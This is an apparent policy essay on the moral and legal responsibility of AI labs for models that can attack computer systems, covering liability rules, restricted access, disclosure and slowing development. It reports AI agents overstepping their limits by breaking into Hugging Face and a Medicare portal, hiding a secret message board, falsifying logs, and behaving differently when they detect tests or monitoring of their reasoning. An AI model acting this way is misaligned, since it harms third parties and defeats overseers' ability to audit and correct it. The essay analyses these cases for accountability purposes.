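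Virologists have altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread between mammals, work known as gain-of-function research. A virus can leak from a laboratory before anyone writes about it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2018) describes how biologists became concerned about which research scientists do, as well as which results they communicate.

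An unreleased frontier model is more like the virus than the journal article, because someone can steal it and it can do damage during a test. A lab therefore seems clearly responsible for how it keeps and uses a dangerous model from the moment the model exists.

*The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas, 2014) examines the view that scientists may decide what to study without morally appraising how others are likely to use the results. This view has very little appeal for a company that chooses its own customers and earns money from the uses. It has some appeal for basic research, because knowledge is valuable, its uses are hard to predict, and governments might be better placed to control them. But the uses of AI models are no longer so hard to predict. AISI has measured offensive ability rising for years, and a lab that trains a more capable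 general model should expect the model to be better at hacking unless the lab has good evidence to the contrary.

This doesn't make it wrong to create such a model, which can help defenders before its release, as Mythos Preview did with Firefox. But a company that creates one must handle it carefully, and if the company releases it, it is also responsible for the misuse it could have foreseen and prevented.

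### When the model attacks someone unasked

In the third case the company loses its best defence, because no free human act comes between it and the harm. The company would struggle to argue that the model made the free choice, because modern law, as Honoré notes, gives legal responsibility only to human beings and to bodies such as companies and states. Even if judges treated a model as an agent, its act would give the company a defence only if it came from a motive the company had not supplied. OpenAI had trained its agents to get high scores, and they seem to have broken into Hugging Face to get one.

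A company seems to have a more promising defence if it could not have foreseen the harm. In a 2004 article the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We blame the maker or operator of an ordinary machine because they can predict and control what it does. A learning machine acquires its behaviour from experience rather than from rules an engineer wrote, so what it will do may be impossible to predict. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame people for what they could neither predict nor control, and that blaming the machine would make no sense. He thought society would have to do without such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

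The description fits frontier models better than it fitted the machines of 2004. But the argument demands too much foresight before anyone can be blamed. Someone who leaves the gate open for a savage dog is to blame when it bites, even though they could not predict whom it would bite or when. It is generally enough to foresee the kind of harm. In Moore's example, a man carelessly drops a can of nitroglycerin. If it explodes and kills somebody, that is the kind of harm whose risk made him careless. If the can instead cuts the victim's toe and he bleeds to death, it arguably is not. When a company tells agents to practise hacking with reduced safeguards, a break-in at another organisation is the kind of harm it could foresee.

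The warning signs before the attack count against OpenAI too. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. When the company wiped the agents' secret message board, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. Ignorance excuses a company only if it could not reasonably have been expected to find out. Two months is a long time to leave unauthorised traffic unexplained when it comes from agents trained in hacking, even though warning signs look clearer in hindsight and a big network produces plenty of strange traffic that means nothing.

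Another reply to Matthias is that there may sometimes be nobody to blame, but the victim need not therefore bear the loss. Legislators could make labs pay for harm even when they are not at fault, as the law already does with employers and dog owners. The victim would then be compensated, but might still reasonably want somebody to admit fault.

Even when someone at a company was careless, outsiders may struggle to identify them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that saying who is morally responsible for the result is difficult, even in principle. AI labs have the same problem. One team writes the exercises, another builds the sandbox, a third reduces the safeguards and a fourth sees the unusual traffic, and each may have behaved sensibly given what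 it knew. The people involved may also work for different companies. Anthropic's models, for example, got out through test environments run by an outside evaluator.

Thompson argued that individuals remain responsible for what they contributed, even when colleagues also contributed, unless ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He rejected the easy solutions of blaming whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. Compensation is less of a problem, because a victim can sue the company without identifying who inside it was at fault. When several parties contributed to the harm, courts can often make any one of them pay the whole amount.

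Suing the company may have no consequences for the people inside it, however. Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to record, before each consequential decision, who is making it and who objects. They want to keep individual responsibility clear when committees make decisions, without making one person answer for the failure of a whole institution.

*Acting with AI* (2026) is fairly hopeful about tracing responsibility after an accident. Courts already divide responsibility among employees, contractors and consultants, and the records of what an AI agent did can show how each party contributed. That will work only if the agent cannot edit those records. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents falsified their activity logs during the July incident.

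### How careful is careful enough?

A company that must take reasonable care needs some idea of how much care is reasonable. The best-known answer comes from an American case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor and sank, with nobody aboard to save her. Deciding *United States v. Carroll Towing* in 1947, Judge Learned Hand had to say whether her owner should have kept someone on board. He suggested comparing three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of the accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

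B < P × L.

Weil clarifies in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that P should be the amount by which a precaution reduces the probability of harm, since precautions rarely remove a danger altogether.

Suppose a lab can buy a $50 million safeguard that cuts the chance of its model causing a $10 billion loss from 2% to 0.5%. P is the reduction, 1.5 percentage points, so the safeguard prevents an expected loss of 0.015 × $10 billion, or $150 million. That is three times its cost, so the lab would be careless to leave it out.

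Labs know what some precautions cost. Amodei has said that a filter against requests about biological weapons adds about 5% to the cost of running Anthropic's models (Weber and Renbarger, 2026, *Anthropic's Throwdown on AI Safety Almost Got Lost*). He expects some companies won't pay for such work unless the law requires it. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, Hand held that a whole industry can be careless, so a lab that leaves out a worthwhile filter could not defend itself merely by showing that its competitors leave it out too.

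P is much harder to know. In the example, the safeguard is worth buying if it reduces the risk by more than half a percentage point. An expert who thinks it reduces the risk by 0.1 points would value it at $10 million, and one who thinks 3 points would value it at $300 million, so the formula gives opposite answers. For new kinds of AI accident, there is very little experience to show which expert is right. A court can sometimes manage without a precise figure. In 1966 the Privy Council in London, deciding an Australian case about oil that had caught fire in Sydney Harbour, held that a reasonable person guards against even a very small risk if the possible harm is great enough. That principle helps when the precaution is cheap, but not much when it is a six-month delay.

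A different problem arises when the company could not pay for the loss. Suppose the same lab is worth $100 billion and the possible loss is $1 trillion. By Hand's formula, the lab should spend up to $15 billion on the safeguard. But the lab cannot lose more than it has, so its shareholders gain at most $1.5 billion from the safeguard. A lab run purely for their benefit would refuse to spend $5 billion on it, even though it is well worth that price.

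The formula also has a gap that matters for whether labs should slow down. Courts use it to judge how carefully someone did something, and rarely to judge whether he should have done it at all. Weil's example is a car accident, after which a judge will ask whether the driver was careful, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. In the invented example, a lab that buys the safeguard still leaves other people with an expected loss of $50 million (0.5% of $10 billion), and it would owe none of that if a court accepted its precautions. If the lab trained twice as many such models, it would impose twice the risk and still owe nothing.

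### Should a careful company still have to pay?

Under strict liability, a company would be responsible for harm its model makes possible however careful it had been, just as someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger has to compensate the people they injure. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that this rule should apply to developers of frontier AI. They would have to consider the whole risk when deciding whether to train another model, and how soon. They would also have a reason to invent better safeguards, whereas a duty of reasonable care might require only those that are already standard. Courts would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a field they barely understand.

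Strict liability alone doesn't solve the problem of losses too large to pay, so Weil proposes to charge companies for catastrophes they risked but didn't cause, while they can still pay. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million altogether. A jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. The company would pay that amount in punitive damages, divided among the victims, so each would receive an extra $20 million.

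Those damages would be 200 times the actual harm, and Weil admits that American courts dislike such high ratios. Courts also normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages. Weil thinks state courts or legislators could change both rules. He would also make labs buy more insurance as their models' dangerous abilities increased, so an insurer would have to be satisfied before a model went into use. The 0.2% would be as hard to estimate as Hand's P. Weil replies that every way of controlling AI risk relies on a similar estimate, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed. He was still defending this combination of strict liability, insurance and punitive damages in a talk announced by Harvard College (2026).

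Strict liability for dangerous activities also faces legal obstacles. It has traditionally covered injury and property damage, and Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* concedes that a court might have to extend it to cover stolen data. Software companies have mostly avoided such lawsuits by disclaiming liability in their contracts with customers. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* attributes much of the industry's success to this freedom from liability, and warns that lawsuits could end that success. Weil answers that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise useful research directly. This seems right in principle, but it assumes that juries will set damages at roughly the correct level.

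Liability also affects how victims behave, since an organisation that expects a lab to pay for every break-in has less reason to install security updates. Weil's own proposal for accidents in general would split the loss between injurer and victim in some cases where neither was careless.

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI companies should be responsible for the harm they cause "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", with responsibility divided according to fault (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). This fault-based rule suits a company that regards itself as careful, since it would owe nothing for accidents that happened despite its precautions.

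Amodei said that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued, though many companies would like that protection. He also said that liability was not enough by itself and that regulation should be added to it. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability with immunity for companies that accept measures such as outside audits, and with funds that compensate victims regardless of who was at fault.

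Ramakrishnan, a critic of relying on liability, gives him some support on that last point, arguing that fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their own models. Society depends heavily on developers to do this because they are often the only ones who can.

Different cases may call for different kinds of liability. Fault-based liability seems sensible when a customer misuses a model, since the customer did the harm deliberately and a court can examine how good the company's filters were. The case for strict liability is much stronger when a model attacks somebody without being asked to. No other wrongdoer can share the cost, and under a fault rule the victim would have to prove what reasonable care required inside a test it knew nothing about. Even under strict liability, the victim would have to find out whose model had attacked it, which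 Hugging Face learned only when OpenAI came forward.

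## What does a company owe others once its model can attack computer systems?

A duty to handle a model carefully is too vague to check, so it helps to divide it into specific tasks. A company whose model can attack computer systems should contain and test it before using it, guard its weights, and limit who can use its dangerous abilities. The company should also warn the people who defend computer systems and help them prepare, tell victims promptly when the model breaks into their systems, and withdraw the model if the safeguards fail. Hardly anyone in the industry objects to these duties in principle, but people disagree about how much a company owes on each, and to whom.

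### Containing the model and guarding its weights

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after what the company called "a successful alignment review". The forum writer joanv, in *joanv's shortform*, quotes that phrase from the model's system card (a document that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks). Anthropic was right to review the model before using it, but it both designed the review and judged the result, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the review was to pass.

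That June, an OpenAI agent was answering a question about public medical spending, as part of an internal test, when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In one way this is more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had told the Hugging Face agents to practise hacking, whereas the Medicare agent had the sort of task that people give to an office assistant. (It did lack the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.)

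An agent like this is hard to contain because it needs the web to do its job. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reproduces an email in which OpenAI explained that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface. Legitimate visitors use the same interface, so a list of approved websites would not have prevented this if the portal was on it. OpenAI could have given the agent saved copies of web pages, or run a monitor that cut the agent off when it began probing a server. Either precaution might have made the test slower or less realistic, but OpenAI should probably accept that, since otherwise the risk falls on people who never agreed to take part in the test.

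Anthropic delayed pretraining partly to protect its model weights better, and it told prospective shareholders so in October, according to Tech Trenches. The newsletter doubts much of what Anthropic says about restraint but believes this delay was real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also points out that only Anthropic decides when the protection is good enough.

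A company with a restricted model has to control who can log in as well as guard the weights. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. This is less serious than a stolen copy, because a company can shut out an intruder who is using its service. But it shows that each additional user of a restricted model gives intruders another way in.

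### From GPT-2 to Mythos

AI companies have held models back since at least 2019. In February of that year, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use for fake news and spam, and published only the smallest version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release gave OpenAI time to check for misuse before each step. But two graduate students had published their own model the size of the full GPT-2 in August, so the last few months of waiting protected people less than OpenAI might have hoped.

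Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, sees the Mythos episode as the same routine, in which a company frightens the press with a model and then sells it. He is right that fear is good publicity. But the danger of GPT-2 was mostly a guess in 2019, whereas in 2026 software makers were confirming and fixing the flaws that Mythos Preview found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

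Anthropic announced the model on 7 April together with a sharing scheme, described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eleven partners got access at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. So did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and a public report within 90 days.

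Anthropic published its first update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 22 May, well before the deadline. The company said that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of these flaws. Anthropic did not give a total for how many of the ten thousand its partners had fixed.

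Anthropic disclosed more about open-source software. Mythos Preview had searched more than 1,000 projects and reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of them, and found that about 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Its severity ratings were often too high, but its reports were still useful. Anthropic had told the maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75.

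The last figure, about one in seven, is low partly because many of the reports were recent, and the industry's convention gives a software maker 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic admitted that the number also reflected a real problem. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to send its reports more slowly. Business customers, by contrast, had used Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary commercial model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. They had paid staff who could change the code without asking anyone outside the company.

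On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. It wrote in its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. But by Amodei's account, Anthropic stopped holding the model back that same month. It is hard to tell from outside whether the company made a breakthrough in a few days or lowered its standard.

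Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back, as Tech Trenches quotes him. In his November essay, he made the broader claim that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead. This is plausible, since customers would surely have paid for the best programming model in the world. But nobody outside the company can check how much it gave up. Anthropic itself could use the model throughout, and was due to charge the partners for it once their free credits ran out. Some outsiders also suspected that the company lacked the computers to offer such a large model to everybody at a reasonable price, in which case it gave up less than Amodei suggests.

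Anthropic has since widened access. In August it opened the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 to more defenders and offered open-source developers $35 million of free use, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). On 6 October it replaced its single level of vetted access with three and moved the original partners into one of them.

### Dividing one model between the public and vetted users

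Anthropic had kept a whole model from the public, but with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tried to withhold only some of the model's abilities. When Astra's release began on 3 September, ordinary customers were to get a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers got its full cyber abilities. OpenAI said it would gradually give more defenders access with looser filters through a programme called Daybreak.

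Releasing the model with filters lets people get help with a spreadsheet without waiting for the world to repair its software. But the public's safety then depends on the filters, which sometimes fail, according to OpenAI's own figures. Withholding the whole model avoids that problem but also blocks its harmless uses.

Vetting is meant to keep out dangerous users, but the model itself may also be dangerous. In September AISI reported that a pre-release version of Astra, tested with OpenAI's cyber filters off, sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned task. It did this several times as often as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks all took place in a simulation, and the public version may well behave better with the filters on.

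But the vetted users are the ones who get looser filters. An honest security team at a bank could ask Astra to test the bank's own network and find that the model had also attacked a supplier. So a company that gives out these abilities should probably check where its customers will run the model, as well as who they are. The organisations that joined in June had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access.

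### How long does a head start last?

Holding a model back protects people only if defenders can find a flaw, confirm it, write a fix and get everyone to install it before other developers match the model.

The developers to watch are those who publish open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models four months older, and V4-Pro about as well as one five months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. From these results, AISI estimated that open models are four to seven months behind. It put less weight on the network result because it had fewer networks than tasks, and it warned that open models might not repeat the big jump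 that Mythos Preview had made.

Later evidence is mixed. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was well below the newest frontier models. Then Zhipu AI, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, released GLM-5.3. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry gives the newer estimate of six to seven months, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines cyber tests.

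Anthropic's researchers sounded more alarmed. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in between 64% and 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, and their conclusion makes Claude look good. Barry's figure suggests they may also have been slightly early in saying that comparable models had arrived. The American testers published their assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, and a lag of six or seven months would put it level with the frontier of February or March, before Mythos Preview was announced in April. But the two groups measured different things, and a disagreement of a month or two doesn't change much for a defender.

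If defenders have a window of about six months from when they get the model, a software maker that needs three months to find a flaw, fix it and distribute the repair has time to spare. With AISI's lower figure of four months, it would still have one month left.

If owners replace their factory control systems every ten years, and the replacements are spread evenly, about 5% of those systems will be replaced during a six-month delay. Doubling the delay to a year would raise that to only 10%. Peter Haigh of the NCSC advises owners to take old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them properly, Infosecurity Magazine reports. A few months may be enough to disconnect a machine, even when replacing it would take years. But some machines have to stay connected, and holding a model back does very little for their owners.

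Companies that join late also have less time to make repairs. The power and water companies that joined Project Glasswing on 2 June had about fifteen weeks before the American assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared, just enough for a three-month repair if they had started on the first day. Anthropic had good reason to begin with the big technology companies, because their fixes also reach hospitals and power stations, but this gave the most time to the organisations that can make repairs fastest.

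Each patch also shows attackers the flaw it fixes while some users still haven't updated. So a company that counts only the patches published during its delay will overestimate how much good it has done.

### Telling the victim

The Medicare case is a useful test of whether disclosure was prompt because the Australian parliament has published almost 100 pages of the correspondence. The dates below come from Information Age and are in Australian time. Some outlets date the first two events a day earlier.

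| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The OpenAI agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
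| 24 September | The breach becomes public |

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to discover what its agent had done, and only through a review of past tests. That review covered "billions" of runs, too many to read by hand. But the breach came more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so noticing it at the time would have given OpenAI a clear warning that its agents would break into real systems to find an answer.

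The next delay, of about four weeks, is harder to excuse because OpenAI now knew. It told the Australians that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A false alarm would have wasted the agency's time, but OpenAI could have written before finishing its investigation, "Our software may have broken into your server in June. We will send details when we have them." The agency could then have checked its own records and closed the hole. The convention of keeping a flaw secret for 90 days does not justify the delay either, because it is meant to give the owner time to make repairs, and this owner did not yet know.

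OpenAI also sent its email to a public mailbox for tips about security weaknesses. Independent researchers usually report potential flaws there, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The message described a "security vulnerability", and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. A company whose product has broken into a government system should telephone someone at the agency.

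The harm seems to have been small. The agent read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed. It later admitted that its models "took actions we did not intend", as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable", and his government set up a taskforce that will consider, among other things, whether anyone committed a crime.

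Albanese's anger is understandable, but his own government's systems failed to detect the break-in, and the news took nine days to reach his office from the mailbox. Quick disclosure by the company helps much less if nobody is ready to receive it. Governments could reduce the problem cheaply by giving the labs one number to call and making sure somebody answers it.

### Withdrawing a model

A company should switch off a model if its safeguards fail badly enough, but it is hard to decide how severe the failure must be. Every filter fails sometimes, and a company that switched off its model after every failure could not keep it in service.

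A sensible test is whether the failure gives attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere. In April, when Mythos Preview was far ahead of anything the public could use, a reliable trick for getting past its safeguards would have been a good reason to withdraw it. After GLM-5.3 the case would be weaker, because an attacker who lost access could download a model that comes close. (This does not excuse a company for leaving a known gap open, since closing one is usually much cheaper than withdrawing the model.)

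Withdrawing a model also hurts defenders. The American order in June suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it stopped people from using them to repair software as well as to attack it. Dividing access by type of user reduces this harm, because a company could cut off the public version while leaving a hospital's security team connected. It could also remove only the model's hacking abilities.

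### Who gets defended?

When access to a model is restricted, somebody has to choose who gets it, and in 2026 that was mostly the company selling the model. All eleven launch partners of Anthropic's Project Glasswing have their headquarters in the United States, and two of them, Amazon and Google, are major investors in Anthropic. Anthropic had sensible grounds for choosing them, but the choice would be easier to trust if somebody without a financial interest had made it.

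Smaller countries have more reason to complain. Anthropic estimated that for most partners in the June expansion, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the number of people affected is a reasonable way to do the most good with limited places. But Australia has fewer than 30 million people, so an attack on a system that serves only Australians, like the Medicare portal, could never affect that many. The same is true of Denmark's tax office or Ghana's hospitals. People in these countries do benefit from safer phones and web browsers, and NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But neither of these repairs the software that a small country wrote for itself.

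Anthropic has acknowledged some of this. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so its roughly 200 partners are a very small start. In April it had suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be best placed to run the work. In October security professionals were still applying to Anthropic rather than to such a body, and its *Cyber Verification Program* is not open to people on its free plan.

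Volunteer maintainers have a different complaint. Anthropic searched their code for flaws and sent them the results, but someone who maintains a program in the evenings may not welcome forty urgent bug reports. The original offer included $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in cash, and the $35 million added in August was also free use. A model can help by writing patches, but a person still has to check that each patch works and doesn't break something else. If a company builds a model that finds flaws faster than people can fix them, it should probably pay for more of the repairs.

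The most radical objection is that companies shouldn't restrict access at all, because open models would protect more people. AISI gives this view some support. An organisation can run an open model on its own computers without sending confidential code to anyone, and no provider can change the model or take it away. That would have helped a defender who relied on Fable 5 in June. Open models are also cheaper. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. At those prices, a small country or a school could test its own network every week. Even Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can benefit defenders.

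An open release reaches attackers and defenders on the same day, but attackers have less to do. A criminal needs only one working flaw and can use it immediately, while a school has to find the flaw, fix it without breaking anything and then look for the next one. Safeguards don't make up the difference because users can remove them, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* argues that open models have fallen far behind on safety anyway.

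The argument for openness gets stronger with time, though. Once comparable open models exist, attackers can use those, so a company that still withholds its own model from ordinary defenders is mostly hindering the defenders. Based on the 2026 figures, comparable open models arrive about half a year after a model first appears. A company that wants to restrict access for longer than that should have to explain why.

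## What would extra time buy?

A company can handle its current model carefully and still be building the next one too fast. The main argument for slowing down has three premises:

1. AI capabilities are improving faster than people's ability to understand and control the models.
2. Some of the failures that could result would be impossible to undo.
3. With more time, people could make those failures much less likely.

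If all of this is true, slowing down reduces the danger, and labs should do it unless the drawbacks are too great. But someone could agree that AI is advancing faster than safety and still doubt that another year would help. The argument also depends on the proposed slowdowns gaining a useful amount of time, and some of them gain very little.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei gave two reasons in September 2026 for wanting a slowdown. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei accepted that the attack did very little economic damage. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that was just as badly aligned might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network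 of hijacked computers), perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

That fear depends on the agents' abilities growing while their alignment stays as bad as it was in July. If developers fixed the alignment problem first, more capable agents would be less of a worry, so Amodei's two reasons are parts of one argument about whether capabilities or alignment is improving faster.

Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 because he couldn't see what anyone would do with the extra time. He thought studying the alignment of that year's weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in interesting ways, so researchers can now learn from them. Amodei now believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

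He is probably right about the experiments. But people could have used extra time in 2023 for work that didn't need capable models, such as protecting model weights or getting independent evaluators into the labs, which he is asking for now. His reasoning could also justify putting off a slowdown forever, since the models of 2028 will presumably teach researchers more than those of 2026. The best time to slow down would be when models are good enough to learn from and can't yet do irreparable harm, but it's hard to know when that is.

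### Is AI really speeding up AI research?

The worry about recursive self-improvement is that the loop speeds up, because each model does more of the work on its successor, which therefore arrives sooner. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that each round leaves less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build another. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

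As recently as August, Anthropic's findings gave some support to people who thought this loop was weak. Its safety policy sets a threshold at two years' normal progress in one year, provided that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration. The company said in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company was fairly confident the 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI, although it thought AI had become a key factor in keeping progress fast.

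These findings are now out of date. After eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's progress is roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if progress were really 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length. On an index that combines the models' scores on many tests, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

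METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from the use of AI. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, instead of 2 times.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its report, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

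There are good reasons to doubt the exact size of the speed-up. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive. Mowshowitz, who is convinced that the speed-up is real, accepts that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate. The case for a lasting change depends partly on three models that Anthropic has not released.

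The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This is a reasonable excuse, but McCandlish admits that withholding the causes also protects commercial secrets.

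Anthropic's staff make much bigger claims for AI than METR does. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. People seem to overestimate how much AI helps them. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users about the value of their work that spring, its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research on this tendency to overestimate.

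The staff's figure could be right without contradicting METR's. Suppose developing a model takes a year, and researchers spend six months writing code and six months waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the coding takes two weeks and the whole project takes six and a half months, so the lab works a little over 1.8 times as fast. Making the coding instantaneous would only raise this to 2, unless AI also reduced the number of experiments or the time they took.

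Whether the loop runs away therefore depends a good deal on bottlenecks, and data may be one. AI can generate any number of mathematics problems and keep the ones whose answers check out, but reliable training data is much harder to produce for work whose quality nobody can check automatically. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how this might slow the loop. METR looked for bottlenecks in data, computing power and research methods, and saw no evidence of one that would significantly limit progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view changed several times as it learned more.

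Tim Fist, Khan and colleagues conclude in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the evidence points to rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but that it is less clear how much automation would accelerate capabilities or how severe the risks would be. That still seems a fair reading after METR's report. But the argument for slowing down doesn't depend on AI improving itself in a runaway loop. If capabilities now improve twice as fast, a safety team that used to have a year to prepare for the next level of capability has six months.

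### Can people keep up with the models?

AI can speed up safety research too, but probably less than it speeds up capabilities research, so safety researchers would still fall behind. Training works best when a program can score the result, as it can with code, but nobody has a comparably simple check for whether a model is honest.

Some existing checks are becoming less reliable. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that safety testers found GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Developers also check a model by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working out an answer. When testers told Astra that somebody was reading its chain of thought, it wrote much less. Good behaviour in a test is now weaker evidence that a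 model is safe, although these findings don't prove that Astra behaves badly when it thinks nobody is looking.

Anthropic has trouble keeping track of its own progress. In its October filing for prospective shareholders, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, unlike the unlikely dangers that companies list in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic also warned in the filing that, as Claude does more of the company's work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes", as Zinner quotes it, and that people may find these processes hard to understand and control.

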